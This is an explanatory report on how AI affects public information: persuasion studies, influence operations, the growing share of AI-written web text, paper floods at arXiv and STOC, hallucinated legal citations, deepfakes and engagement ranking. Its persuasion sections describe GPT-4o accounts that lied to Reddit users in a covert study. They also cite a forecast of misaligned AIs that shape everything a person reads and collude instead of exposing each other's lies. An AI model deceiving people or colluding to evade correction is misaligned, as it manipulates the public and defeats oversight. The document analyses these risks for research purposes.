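- People who choose to answer a campaign's text may already agree with it, or may be unusually curious. Either would make them different from paid participants.
- An unwanted text may annoy some of the 983,000 who do not reply.
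- Some of those who change their minds will not vote, and others will pass the arguments on to friends.
- The other side may be texting the same people.

Researchers know least about the last of these. In the 2024 experiment, each participant talked with a chatbot supporting one candidate, so it did not measure the effect of hearing from both. The simplest assumption is that the two effects offset each other, which would leave the Harris chatbot with a net gain of about one voter in 53.

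Futurism reports that false information swayed participants as much as factual information did. Two dishonest campaigns could therefore misinform the people they reached even if their effects on the vote cancelled out completely.

The example also shows how much a ready-made audience matters. Someone who controlled a chatbot with a million users would not have to text anyone. If stealth persuasion worked on 1% of them, it would persuade 10,000 people, many times more than the texting campaign would, even though the campaign's conversations are far more persuasive. The 1% is uncertain because the true effect may have been zero, and it comes from a study in which researchers paid people to keep using the chatbot.

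### Covert influence operations

Governments and companies also run covert operations to influence the public. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has reported since 2024 on operations that used its models, including some from Russia, China and Iran. Tadepalli notes that none of the five operations in the first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale, which measures how far an operation spreads beyond the accounts that started it. A score of 2 means the operation never gained a substantial real audience. Many operators used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was answering.

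That is good evidence that cheap, fluent text was not enough to find an audience, but it is weaker evidence about the present. The operations used models that predate the experiments in which AI beat expert persuaders, and a developer can report only the operations it discovers. The scale also measures spread rather than changes in belief, so an operation aimed at a small group, such as the staff of one ministry, could score low and still succeed.

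More recently, the Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, uncovered hundreds of fake accounts that argued against export controls and for allowing the chipmaker Nvidia to sell to China. Tadepalli doubts that they changed anyone's mind, but nobody appears to have measured it. Such accounts may serve mainly to make it look as though the public agrees.

### Does a lack of visible effects mean that AI is a weak persuader?

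Tadepalli argues that the experiments test an unusually easy kind of persuasion. Participants have agreed to pay attention, they treat the chatbot as a trustworthy source, and their willingness to take part suggests that they do not hold their views very strongly. A canvasser on a doorstep has none of these advantages. Simon, who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly argues that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still.

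Cost estimates fit this argument. Zhongren Chen and colleagues, cited by Simon, estimate that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for traditional campaigning. The saving is modest even though AI makes the conversation itself almost free, presumably because a campaign still has to pay to reach people.

*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026) is an article for Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. Linch estimates that AI's overall persuasive ability is between that of a typical person and that of a typical professional, giving more weight to the apparent lack of real-world influence than to the experiments. Much of the difference between this estimate and the laboratory results comes from how persuasion is defined. Linch includes capturing attention,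 building relationships and spreading ideologies, while the experiments measured only what happens once two parties are talking.

Linch also describes a case in which AI did persuade people outside the laboratory. Researchers in Zurich secretly ran accounts using OpenAI's GPT-4o on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts were more persuasive than about 98% of human users. When OpenAI had contractors rate written arguments of the same kind, GPT-4o reached only about the 78th percentile. The Reddit accounts lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor.

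The Zurich study was unethical, but Linch thinks its deception made it more realistic, because a real manipulator would lie too. The study also supports the view that attention is the main obstacle to mass persuasion, since everyone who posts on the forum it used has already agreed to listen.

#### The argument from the polls

Tadepalli offers one piece of evidence from the election results that AI messages did not change many minds. If they had, the side that used them most should have gained support late in the campaign, and polls would have partly missed the gain. Republicans bought most of the AI ads, yet polls in key races underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

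This argument is weak because it rests on one election, in which turnout, the national mood and pollsters' methods could all have caused polling errors of several points. If AI ads gained the Republicans one point but other factors led the Democrats to beat the polls by five, the Democrats would still have beaten the polls by four overall.

The timing is also a problem, because much of the money was spent well before the election. Wesleyan Media Project had counted nearly $80 million by early September, and Rogelberg gives a total of $137 million in October. Polls in the last weeks would have included anyone those ads had already persuaded, so that persuasion would not appear as polling error. Most of the spending went on video ads, so the result is weak evidence about chatbots. The polling error is evidence against a huge swing caused by AI ads, but it cannot rule out an effect of a point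 or two. A campaign could test for an effect that small by withholding its ads from randomly chosen areas and comparing the votes.

#### Why small effects might still matter

Velez and colleagues accept that effects as small as theirs could matter in a close election. George W. Bush won the presidency in 2000 by carrying Florida by 537 votes. A voter who switches candidates changes the margin by two votes, so the 50 to 160 switchers in the table would change it by about 100 to 320. To overturn a 537-vote margin, a campaign would have to text between roughly 1.7 and 5.5 million people, even if nobody's opinion drifted back and the other side did nothing. Overturning an election this way would be a serious political harm, but it would not show that voters had become worse at working out what is true.

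Effects of this size are also very hard to detect. On the yes-or-no question about UBI, the stealth estimate had a margin of error of about 2.7 pp. Reducing that to 1 pp would take about seven times as many respondents, or 18,000. At the same response rate, the researchers would have had to invite about 35 million voters. A small, widespread effect could therefore have gone unnoticed, but this is not evidence that one exists.

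#### Chatbots that people already consult

Getting voters' attention is much less of a problem when they start the conversation themselves. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who asked Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for strategic advice on the Los Angeles mayoral election. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass. A chatbot company that wanted to influence such a voter would not have to seek her out.

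The size of this audience is uncertain. *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports a May 2026 poll of 1,892 people in which 15% said they were likely to use a chatbot to learn about candidates, compared with 68% for news articles and 62% for friends, family or colleagues. Anthropic's figures, which Velez and colleagues cite, look much smaller. In late September 2026, about 0.5% of US conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

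Both sets of figures can be right, because one counts people and the other counts conversations. If someone has 200 conversations and asks about the election in one of them, only 0.5% of their conversations are about the election, but that one may influence their vote.

Familiarity could also make a chatbot more persuasive. Participants in the field experiment had used their chatbot for only about four weeks before the persuasion began. Those who trusted it shifted their views somewhat more than those who did not (0.060 versus 0.021 standard deviations), but this difference could be due to chance.

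#### More capable models

A more persuasive model could face the same obstacles, because better arguments alone would not make people listen. The more worrying forecasts assume that AI will also gain control over what people see. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* considers systems that pursue goals their developers did not intend. Such systems could influence a person directly and also influence their allies and social media feed, until AI had shaped nearly everything that person read. Competing AI systems might not correct one another, because they cooperated or because nobody had set them up to catch each other's lies.

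In the formula, such systems would raise the number of people reached and the share who engage, and opposing messages would undo less of the effect. This is conjecture that today's experiments do not test. The lack of visible persuasion in 2026 does not refute it, since Tadepalli explicitly leaves out the case of an AI that controls a platform and manipulates its recommendations.

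## How much public content is machine-made, and who sees it?

AI can also influence people who never talk to a chatbot, through the articles, reviews and comments they read online. Its influence depends on how much of this material is machine-made, who reads it and whether it is accurate. Researchers know far more about how much is machine-made than about who reads it.

In August 2026, about 24% of the web pages that automated programs could reach contained text that AI had written or edited. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) bases this estimate on 5.1 million pages from 2019 to 2026, taken from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that developers also use to train LLMs. The share was near zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that.

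### Correcting for detectors' errors

AI detectors look for statistical patterns that are more common in machine-made text. They wrongly flag some human writing and miss some AI writing. If a detector flags a share f of all pages, including a share a of the human pages and a share b of the AI pages, then

true AI share = (f − a) / (b − a)

Suppose a detector flags 25% of pages, and is known to flag 4.5% of human pages and 72% of AI pages. The true share of AI pages is then (25 − 4.5) / (72 − 4.5), or about 30%.

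To find a, Visokay and colleagues ran their detectors on 30 snapshots of the web from before 2022, when almost any flag had to be a false alarm. Their main detector, an open model from the company Pangram, flagged 4.5% of the old English pages but 28.5% of those that mixed English with another language. Pangram's more accurate commercial detector flagged two of 20,100 old pages. To find b, the researchers used text known to come from AI. They then combined these error rates in a statistical model that let the false-alarm rate vary with a page's language, length and type of site.

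The narrow margin of error (22.9% to 24.4%) understates the uncertainty in this result. The second detector, Binoculars, was nearly uninformative on real web pages, so the estimate depends mostly on one detector. The researchers also had to assume how the detectors' accuracy changed after 2022. Changing one part of the model at a time gave estimates between 22.3% and 24.2%. But when they instead let the false-alarm rate drift gradually in a smaller trial, the estimate fell to between 9% and 22%, and the recent growth became a decline. The data could not show which assumption was right, because a rise in flagged text can mean either more AI text or more false alarms.

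### Where the machine-made text is

Visokay and colleagues sorted websites into six tiers by PageRank, a score that rises when many well-connected sites link to a site. The top tier includes the sites of WordPress.org, the Internet Archive and the European Union, while the bottom tiers include those of a Swedish rabbit breeder and a dog-walking service in Louisville.

AI text appeared on 27.5% of pages in the least connected tier and 11.6% in the most connected. The two least connected tiers accounted for about four fifths of the growth in AI text since December 2021. This is mostly because they hold 70.5% of all pages, but the share of pages with AI text also rose more there, by 24 percentage points compared with 16 in the other tiers.

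The estimate is 29.5% for .com addresses but about 6% for universities (.edu) and US government bodies (.gov). It is 32.8% for pages only in English and 17.0% for pages with no English, although the second figure is less reliable because the main detector caught only 36% of AI text in other languages.

### Why other counts give different answers

A Pew Research Center study, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026), found signs of AI on just 10% of English pages in July 2026. It used the same archive and Pangram model as Visokay and colleagues, but one reason for the gap is that they left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text. Visokay and colleagues estimate that the detector would have flagged 13% to 19% of English pages if they had included everything, still above Pew's 10%.

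The detector settings also differed. Pew Research Center chose a threshold that matched Pangram's commercial product, and at that setting the model flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT. A stricter setting produces fewer false alarms but probably misses more AI text, and the Pew study did not correct for those misses.

The age of the pages makes an even larger difference. Bestvater and colleagues found signs of AI on 35% of pages dated after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Only 10% to 15% of all pages carry a date, so this group may not be typical. But *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) also found 35% for websites newly added to the Internet Archive by mid-2025.

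The highest figure comes from Graphite, a search-optimisation firm. Its *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans* (2026) used three detectors to classify 55,400 English articles and rated 49.9% of those published in early 2026 as mainly AI-generated. Graphite's 2025 study used only one detector, and its estimates were 3.3 percentage points higher on average.

In *DeGenTWeb*, He and Govindan (2026) counted whole websites that consist mostly of machine text. They tested 15 pages per site so that errors on single pages would largely cancel out, and mislabelled only 0.12% of human-written sites. Their count is a minimum because the detector missed all 67 test sites they made with an updated AI website builder in September 2026.

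Newspapers use less AI than most new websites. Russell, Karpinska and colleagues (2025), in *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, examined 186,507 articles from 1,528 US newspapers. A detector classified 5.2% of the articles as AI-generated and 3.9% as a mix of human and AI writing.

| Study | Text it counted | Period | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphite | New English articles, mainly AI | Early 2026 | 50% |
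| Dolezal and colleagues | New English websites, any AI | Mid-2025 | 35% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages dated after ChatGPT's release, any AI | July 2026 | 35% |
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, any AI | August 2026 | 24% |
| He and Govindan | New English websites, mostly AI | January–July 2026 | 21% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, any AI | July 2026 | 10% |
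| Russell and colleagues | US newspaper articles, any AI | Summer 2025 | 9% |

It is harder to explain why Graphite's share levelled off near half in early 2025, just as Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up. Part of the reason is that Graphite measures new articles, while Visokay and colleagues measure everything online at a given moment. If half of new pages come from AI, the overall share keeps rising toward half as they accumulate, but it should rise more and more slowly unless something else changes. AI may have increased the number of new pages, people may be using it to rewrite old ones, or shops and other sites without articles may be catching up in their use of AI. Growth in the measured share would also speed up if more human-written pages were wrongly flagged as AI.

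### Who reads it?

All these studies count a page that nobody visits the same as one with a million readers. PageRank offers a rough correction, because a site's score also represents the share of time that someone following links at random would spend there. Averaged over the whole study, the most connected tier had 4.2% of the pages in Visokay and colleagues' archive but would get 30.2% of this reader's time. Weighting each tier's AI share by reading time suggests that the reader would spend 16% to 21% of their time on pages with AI text. The range is wide because the AI share in some tiers is uncertain.

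Readers often find articles through search engines. According to Graphite's *How Does AI-Generated Content Perform in Search and Answer Engines?*, AI generated only 14% of the articles that rank in Google. An earlier Graphite study, *AI Content & Search*, found that pages with more AI text tended to rank lower.

Bing seems to treat AI text more neutrally. In 2025, He and Govindan ran 10,000 "how to" searches on Bing and found that 13.6% of the sites in the results were mostly machine text. These sites ranked almost as high as the others (a median position of 12, versus 11). In 44% of the searches, at least one of them appeared in the top ten.

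Russell and colleagues found AI text in 1.7% of articles at newspapers with a circulation above 100,000, compared with 9.3% at smaller ones. But at the *New York Times*, the *Washington Post* and the *Wall Street Journal*, the detector flagged 4.5% of opinion articles and 0.7% of news articles. Senators, chief executives and Nobel laureates wrote some of the flagged pieces, so AI text may have more influence on opinion pages than its share suggests.

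Counts of web pages can also understate exposure because they leave out chatbot answers, most social media, and the AI summaries that search engines show above their results. Pew Research Center's *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online* (2025) found that about six in ten people in its browsing data visited a search page with such a summary in March 2025.

### Does machine-made mean false?

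"AI-edited" text includes a paragraph that a shop owner wrote and asked a chatbot to polish. The polished version may be as accurate as the original. Dolezal and colleagues point out that such help lets people write in a language they don't speak well.

They also tested whether the web became less accurate as AI text spread. Across 33 monthly samples, the share of false statements did not rise detectably with the share of AI text (correlation −0.19, p = 0.27), although most of the US adults they surveyed believed it had. The test was fairly weak. It compared monthly averages and combined AI-edited pages with fully AI-generated ones, so it could easily have missed a moderate increase in errors on the fully AI-generated pages.

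Russell and colleagues found made-up claims in 41% of the newspaper articles that the detector rated as AI-generated, about eight times the rate for human-written news. Only 7 of 200 flagged articles that the team checked by hand disclosed the use of AI.

The two results are compatible if accuracy depends mainly on how much a person checks before publishing. Either way, the 24% estimate is weak evidence of how much of the web is false.

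### Manufactured agreement

Machine-made text can mislead people who never read it closely. Someone who sees forty comments against a policy may conclude that most people oppose it, even after reading only two. A person or company can create this impression with sockpuppets, which are fake accounts made to look like they belong to independent people. The comments don't need good arguments because the method relies on how many people seem to agree.

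Relying on consensus is often reasonable. Suppose people are right 60% of the time about some yes-or-no question. If ten people reach the same answer independently, and neither answer was more likely at the outset, the chance that they are right is about 98%. If one person controls all ten accounts, the chance is still 60%. A reader who mistakes the second case for the first will be far too confident. Once readers know that such accounts are common, they may start to discount genuine agreement too.

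People also sometimes follow a group even when it is plainly wrong. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch asked people to match lines by length after a group of actors all gave the same wrong answer. Participants went along with the group about a third of the time. When one actor gave the right answer, participants made about a quarter as many errors, so fake accounts may be most persuasive where they can drown out every dissenter.

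The fake accounts that the Midas Project found arguing against controls on chip exports to China fit this method. A congressional aide who read the replies to a post about the controls could have concluded that the public opposed them. To measure this effect, researchers would have to ask readers how many people they think hold the view, as well as whether they hold it themselves.

Before LLMs, the operator of an influence campaign had to pay writers or post nearly identical messages, which investigators could spot. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) warns that AI agents with lasting identities could coordinate while varying what they write, with little human supervision. This forecast will be hard to check because the open Pangram model needs at least 50 words, and many posts and comments are shorter. Current measurements therefore provide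 almost no information about the places where manufactured agreement would matter most.

Search engines can be targets too, because many of them count a link in favor of the page it leads to. Researchers He and Govindan found 32 nearly identical sites that consisted mostly of machine text and carried no advertising. All of them linked to sites in a Russian network whose members pay for links to raise their search ranking.

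### Was supply ever the limit?

*Misinformation reloaded?* (Simon, Altay and Mercier, 2023) makes a strong case against the idea that more machine-made text means more deception. It argues that false content was already plentiful before LLMs and that most people saw little of it. Those who did see it were often looking for it because it suited their views. On this account, demand and attention limit the spread of misinformation, so most additional false content goes unread.

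Much of the recent data fits this argument. AI text is most common on the sites with the fewest links, and the covert operations that OpenAI exposed rarely found an audience. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 Europol report which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Even Graphite's figure for new articles stopped rising at about half. Graphite suspects publishers lost interest when they found AI articles did badly in search.

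The argument is weaker where people want an answer and have no preference about its source. Someone who searches for how to store eggs has to choose from the pages that exist, even if they aren't looking for misinformation. Researchers He and Govindan found 18 sites that shared an advertising account, each covering one narrow subject, such as eggs. Each had between 8,358 and 26,316 posts under the name of a single invented author. Sites like these tend to earn money from one-off visits, so they can survive without anyone seeking them out or coming back.

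A direct test of exposure would be to run an AI detector on the pages people visit. Pew Research Center's browsing study recorded about 2.5 million visits by 900 people, but it looked for pages that mention AI rather than pages that AI wrote.

The objection also depends on people being able to ignore what they don't want. Manufactured agreement can influence someone who only glances at the comments, and courts and journal reviewers have to deal with whatever people submit.

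## What happens when making a claim costs less than checking it?

The effort of writing used to limit how much courts, scientific journals and government offices had to read. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues call this effort an implicit filter, which kept comments, appeals and records requests to roughly what human staff could handle. Because writing well took effort, it was also a rough sign of a serious author, as with the letters to a government agency described earlier.

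An LLM can write a plausible twenty-page submission in a minute or two, but a careful reader may still need an hour to tell whether it is sound. Institutions therefore receive more submissions, and their staff can no longer save time by skimming for bad writing. Moderators at arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, used to skim ten to fifteen abstracts a day. According to the research institute Data & Society, they now see papers that are polished, full of citations and meaningless, and often cannot spot them without reading closely.

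### A worked example

Suppose a journal's reviewers can check 100 papers a day and receive 80, of which 16 are good. Authors then start using AI, and submissions double to 160 a day, 60 more than the reviewers can check. The number of good papers stays at 16, so their share of submissions falls from 20% to 10%.

If the reviewers spend as long on each paper as before, the backlog grows by 60 papers a day. After 30 days, a new paper waits behind 1,800 others, which is 18 days' work. To avoid a backlog, the reviewers would have to spend 37.5% less time on each paper, and they would probably make more mistakes.

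The table shows the effect those mistakes could have if reviewers always accept 90% of good papers, but accept 5% of bad papers when they are careful and 10% when they hurry.

| Situation | Good papers accepted per day | Bad papers accepted per day | Good share of accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 submissions, careful reviewers | 14.4 | 3.2 | 82% |
| 160 submissions, careful reviewers (after hiring more) | 14.4 | 7.2 | 67% |
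| 160 submissions, hurried reviewers | 14.4 | 14.4 | 50% |

Readers who trust a paper because the journal accepted it would be right 82% of the time at first and 50% at the end. Hiring more reviewers prevents only part of the decline.

The reviewers may also slow down. If fluent but empty papers make them spend twice as long on every submission, they can check only 50 a day, too few to keep up with even the original 80.

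The most important assumption is that the number of good papers stays the same. If AI also doubled the number of good papers, the good share would remain 20% and the journal would only need more reviewers. There are signs that quality has fallen at arXiv. Data & Society reports that arXiv's rejection rate was low and stable for years but has climbed sharply since 2023.

### Research papers

arXiv received 9,869 submissions in September 2016. The monthly figure roughly doubled over the next eight years, to 20,569, and doubled again in the two years after that, to 40,363 in September 2026. Data & Society puts the figure for September 2025 at 26,000, so nearly three quarters of the increase since 2024 came after that month.

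Submissions to arXiv in September 2026 generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, according to *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026). It announced that from October 1, each person could submit only two new papers a month and have at most three under consideration at once. Moderators had previously restricted only people who submitted far more papers than anyone could normally write. Boboris calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

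Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said that a fairly small proportion of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up a disproportionate share of moderators' time (Gault, 2026). As a result, good papers can wait days or weeks.

Submissions then rose to a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). Submissions vary with the academic calendar and might have risen further without the limit, so the increase does not prove that it failed. But the limit applies only to the person who submits a paper, so co-authors can take turns, as the astronomy blog telescoper (2026) points out. It also has no effect on the many authors who submit one paper each.

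Avasthi (2026) objects that the amount of science entering the record now depends on how much time moderators have, rather than on how much science people are doing. A researcher whose AI agents run analyses overnight might have three sound results in a month. Avasthi gave Claude a list of grievances to organise into this argument and then revised the draft, so a moderator who rejected everything that sounded like AI would have missed a serious objection.

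The limit followed several other restrictions. In late 2025, arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers unless they had already passed peer review. In January 2026, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an established one. In May, it announced one-year bans for authors who submit AI output without checking it.

According to CERN Courier (2026), a ban requires "incontrovertible evidence", such as a reference to a paper that does not exist or a leftover note from the model with instructions to fill in the real numbers. Fake references are becoming more common. The Next Web describes a study that found them in about one paper in 2,828 in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. That is still less than 0.4% of papers. The rule catches only careless authors, and someone who submits a paper with no substance but genuine references is much harder to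 ban.

#### A conference that asks for videos

The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), a leading computer science conference, are worried about AI-assisted papers even though many of them may be correct. In a document explaining the rules for 2027, the programme committee writes that AI has made it much easier to solve important open problems without understanding them. Authors who do this may be unable to explain their result or answer basic questions about it.

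The new rules limit each author to five submissions. Authors must give their names, post their papers publicly and disclose any substantive use of AI. They must also submit a 20- to 30-minute video in which at least one of them explains the work.

The STOC committee received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and expected 1,200 to 1,600 this time. The public list shows 1,665, or about 17 for each of the committee's 99 members. Other conferences have grown quickly too. The machine learning conference ICLR received 60,000 submissions for 2027, up from 20,000 the year before.

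The video requirement brings back some of the effort that writing used to take. Preparing a talk can take an author hours, and the instructions forbid AI-generated presenters. Reviewers do not have to watch the videos, which total about 700 hours, but they may reject a paper for a poor talk alone. The rule could therefore penalise good researchers who are nervous on camera or speak little English.

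arXiv and STOC now look more closely at who the author is. At arXiv, an established author has to vouch for a newcomer, and STOC's reviewers can see authors' names. A reputation is harder to fake than a paper, but relying on it makes it harder for an unknown researcher with a good idea to get a fair hearing.

### Courts and public offices

In 2023, a federal judge in New York sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in France, has since found 2,334 cases involving invented material (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). A UK tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

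The number of recorded cases is now falling. Charlotin recorded 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth by late November. He credits better AI models for most of the decline and does not consider invented material a major problem. His count leaves out invented material that nobody noticed, and he may still add cases for recent months.

Courts can punish this kind of mistake because it is easy to prove, since anyone can look up whether a cited case exists. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes free tools for doing so. One federal judge barred a California lawyer from a Massachusetts insurance case and ordered the lawyer to pay up to $10,000 of the other side's costs, according to Law360's *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*.

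Hicks also warns of AI-written arguments that hurt the client. These are harder to catch than invented citations because the cases they cite may all be real. A drop in invented citations could therefore mean that filings have improved, or that bad filings have become harder to spot.

AI drafting is much more common than invented citations. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of it in more than a third of the 2026 complaints examined from Santa Clara County, California, compared with almost none in 2022. The exact share is uncertain. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings, so the researchers calibrated their detectors using filings that contained material invented by AI and filings from before ChatGPT.

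The increase is greatest among people without lawyers, according to KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers*. Some of them may have good claims they could not have put into words before. The effort of writing kept out many weak cases, but it also kept out people who lacked the money, education or time to make a strong case. More work for a court can therefore be a sign that more people have access to justice.

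Government offices were already vulnerable to floods of paperwork before LLMs. After the 2020 US election, activists sent so many records requests to local offices that Maricopa County in Arizona had to move staff from running elections to finding documents. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues point out that one person with an LLM could now produce a similar flood, and that many agencies are legally obliged to process every submission.

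They expect overloaded agencies to introduce complicated forms or paid priority channels, which would favour people with more resources. An agency could use AI to sort the submissions, but the system's errors would then determine whose views officials read. This argument is based on how agencies work rather than on counts of AI-written comments, so there is less evidence of overload in public offices than at arXiv.

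### Fabricated images, voices and video

People have also relied on some kinds of evidence because they were hard to fake. *The Generative AI Paradox* (Ferrara, 2026) lists a familiar voice, a familiar face and official-looking paperwork as examples. In early 2024, an employee in Hong Kong joined a video meeting with people who appeared to be senior colleagues, then transferred large sums to several accounts. The attackers had fabricated the meeting using publicly available recordings.

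A fake can take work to deal with even if people soon expose it. In January 2024, automated calls imitating President Biden's voice told an estimated 25,000 people in New Hampshire to skip the primary and save their vote for November. Investigators in several states had to work together to trace the calls. In March 2022, a crude fake video showed Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, calling for surrender. It fooled few people for long, but his government had to spend time refuting it in the first weeks of Russia's invasion.

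#### Can people and detectors spot fakes?

People are poor at recognising synthetic media. *Human performance in detecting deepfakes* (Diel et al., 2024) combined the results of 56 papers and found that people were right about 56% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Average accuracy was 53% for images, 57% for video and 62% for audio. None of these averages was clearly better than chance. The studies used older generators, so people may do worse with current ones.

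Detection software often does well on the fakes its developers use for testing, but less well on fakes from the internet. Chandra and colleagues (2025) built a test called *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from images, audio and video that circulated in 2024. On a standard measure of how well a detector separates real from fake, open-source detectors scored 45% to 50% lower than on older tests. Commercial detectors did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts.

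Even an accurate detector can mislead people when fakes are rare. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 video clips, 10 of them fake, and uses a detector that is right 95% of the time about both real and fake clips. It will flag about 10 fakes and 50 genuine clips, so about five out of six warnings will be wrong. An editor would still have to investigate every flagged clip, and anyone embarrassed by a genuine one could cite the warning as proof that it was fake.

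### The liar's dividend

The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" for the benefit liars gain when they can plausibly dismiss real evidence as fake. They can do this without fabricating anything, as long as the public knows that convincing fakes exist.

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2025) tested the idea in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants learned about a real scandal involving a politician, and some then saw an invented response in which the politician called the story misinformation. When the evidence was a written report, this false denial increased support for the politician, and it worked better than apologising or staying silent.

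The denial mostly failed when participants saw the scandal on video. It also did not reduce their general trust in the media, so the experiments support the idea that such a lie can protect a politician, but not that it makes people distrust everything.

We can learn little about AI from the result for written reports, because politicians could deny a newspaper story long before anyone could generate a video. AI matters more for recordings, where the denial did not work. But Schiff, Schiff and Bueno first published their results in early 2024, before realistic AI video was widely available. People who now see such videos regularly might find the same denial more believable. Repeating the video experiment with a current audience would test this.

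A denial should also be less convincing when other evidence supports the recording. Suppose a video shows a mayor taking a bribe in a restaurant. If the only copy comes from an anonymous account, the mayor can call it fake and nobody can easily prove otherwise. If two other diners also filmed the meeting and the bank has a record of the money, the mayor would have to explain that evidence too. The liar's dividend is therefore likely to be greatest when a recording has little other evidence to support it, as with a single leaked phone call.

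### When AI makes checking cheaper

AI can speed up checking as well as writing. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 debt-collection judgments from the Superior Court of Los Angeles that creditors had won because the other side never responded. They found that human checking was unreliable even without large amounts of AI-written text. The court should not have granted 4% of the judgments. Another 10% required a smaller award, and 32% contained errors that needed correcting before the court granted judgment.

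The researchers then gave reviewers an AI assistant that cited the relevant documents. It reduced errors by up to 62% and review time by up to 34%, with the largest gains on legal requirements that involved searching through many documents. In the journal example, cutting review time by 34% would let reviewers check about 152 papers a day, nearly enough for the 160 they receive. But 34% was the best result from one kind of legal work, and reviewing scientific papers may be harder to speed up.

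Authors can also use AI to check their own work. The STOC 2026 conference offered them an optional review from a tool, based on Google's Gemini model, that looked for gaps in mathematical reasoning. The programme committee never saw these reviews. If authors correct their mistakes before submitting, reviewers have less to do.

An AI reviewer is less useful against authors who want to deceive it, because they can keep revising a bad paper until the AI approves it. The final version may still be wrong but very good at fooling that reviewer.

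#### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a better solution in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems can write a theorem and its proof. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and the steps before it. An AI can make a thousand failed attempts without doing harm, because only a valid proof will pass. Nobody has to trust the AI or read the proof to know that the proof is valid.

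Someone still has to check that the formal theorem means what its author says it means. Suppose an AI claims to have proved that every number of a certain kind is even, but it has defined that kind incorrectly, so that no number qualifies. Lean will accept the proof, because a statement about every member of an empty group is automatically true. Checking the theorem and its definitions usually takes much less time than checking hundreds of pages of proof.

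Translating proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check them, used to be too slow for most research. In December 2020, the mathematician Peter Scholze asked for help checking one of his own difficult theorems because he was not completely sure of the proof. Volunteers took about six months to check the central part and finished the project in July 2022. AI systems can now do much of this translation, so AI is making proofs easier to check as well as easier to write.

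Few other claims can be checked so completely:

| Claim | What a computer can check | What people still have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem is true | Every step of a formal proof | Whether the formal statement has the intended meaning |
| A program has a security flaw | Whether a demonstration attack works | How serious the flaw is |
| A program works correctly | Whether it passes a set of tests | Whether the tests cover enough situations |
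| A court case supports an argument | Whether the case exists and contains the quoted words | Whether it supports the argument |
| A drug is effective | Whether the calculations match the data | Whether the data are genuine and the trial was fair |
| A video shows a real event | Whether the file has known signs of editing | Whether the event happened |
| A policy is fair | Very little | Almost everything |

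A computer can check a claim completely when people can state it exactly and the submission contains everything needed to test it, as with a formal proof. A report of a drug trial can't establish on its own that the patients were real. AI could read the report in seconds and find an error in the statistics, but if the author invented the patients carefully enough, someone would have to inspect the hospital's records or run the trial again to check it.

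A perfect proof checker could identify which of STOC's 1,665 papers contain valid proofs, but the committee would still have to decide which results matter and whether their authors can explain them.

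## How does optimising for engagement and approval change what people are told?

Ranking posts by engagement and training chatbots on people's approval can both make what people are told less accurate, without anyone intending it. A recommender system can only choose among existing posts, while a chatbot writes something new each time, so the two need separate evidence.

### What engagement ranking puts in a feed

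In 2023, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, such as retweeting, replying or staying on a tweet for at least two minutes. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) measured which tweets this favoured. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then rated all the tweets in random order.

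The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), stronger partisanship (0.24) and more hostility toward political opponents (0.24). They also left readers feeling somewhat worse about those opponents (0.17).

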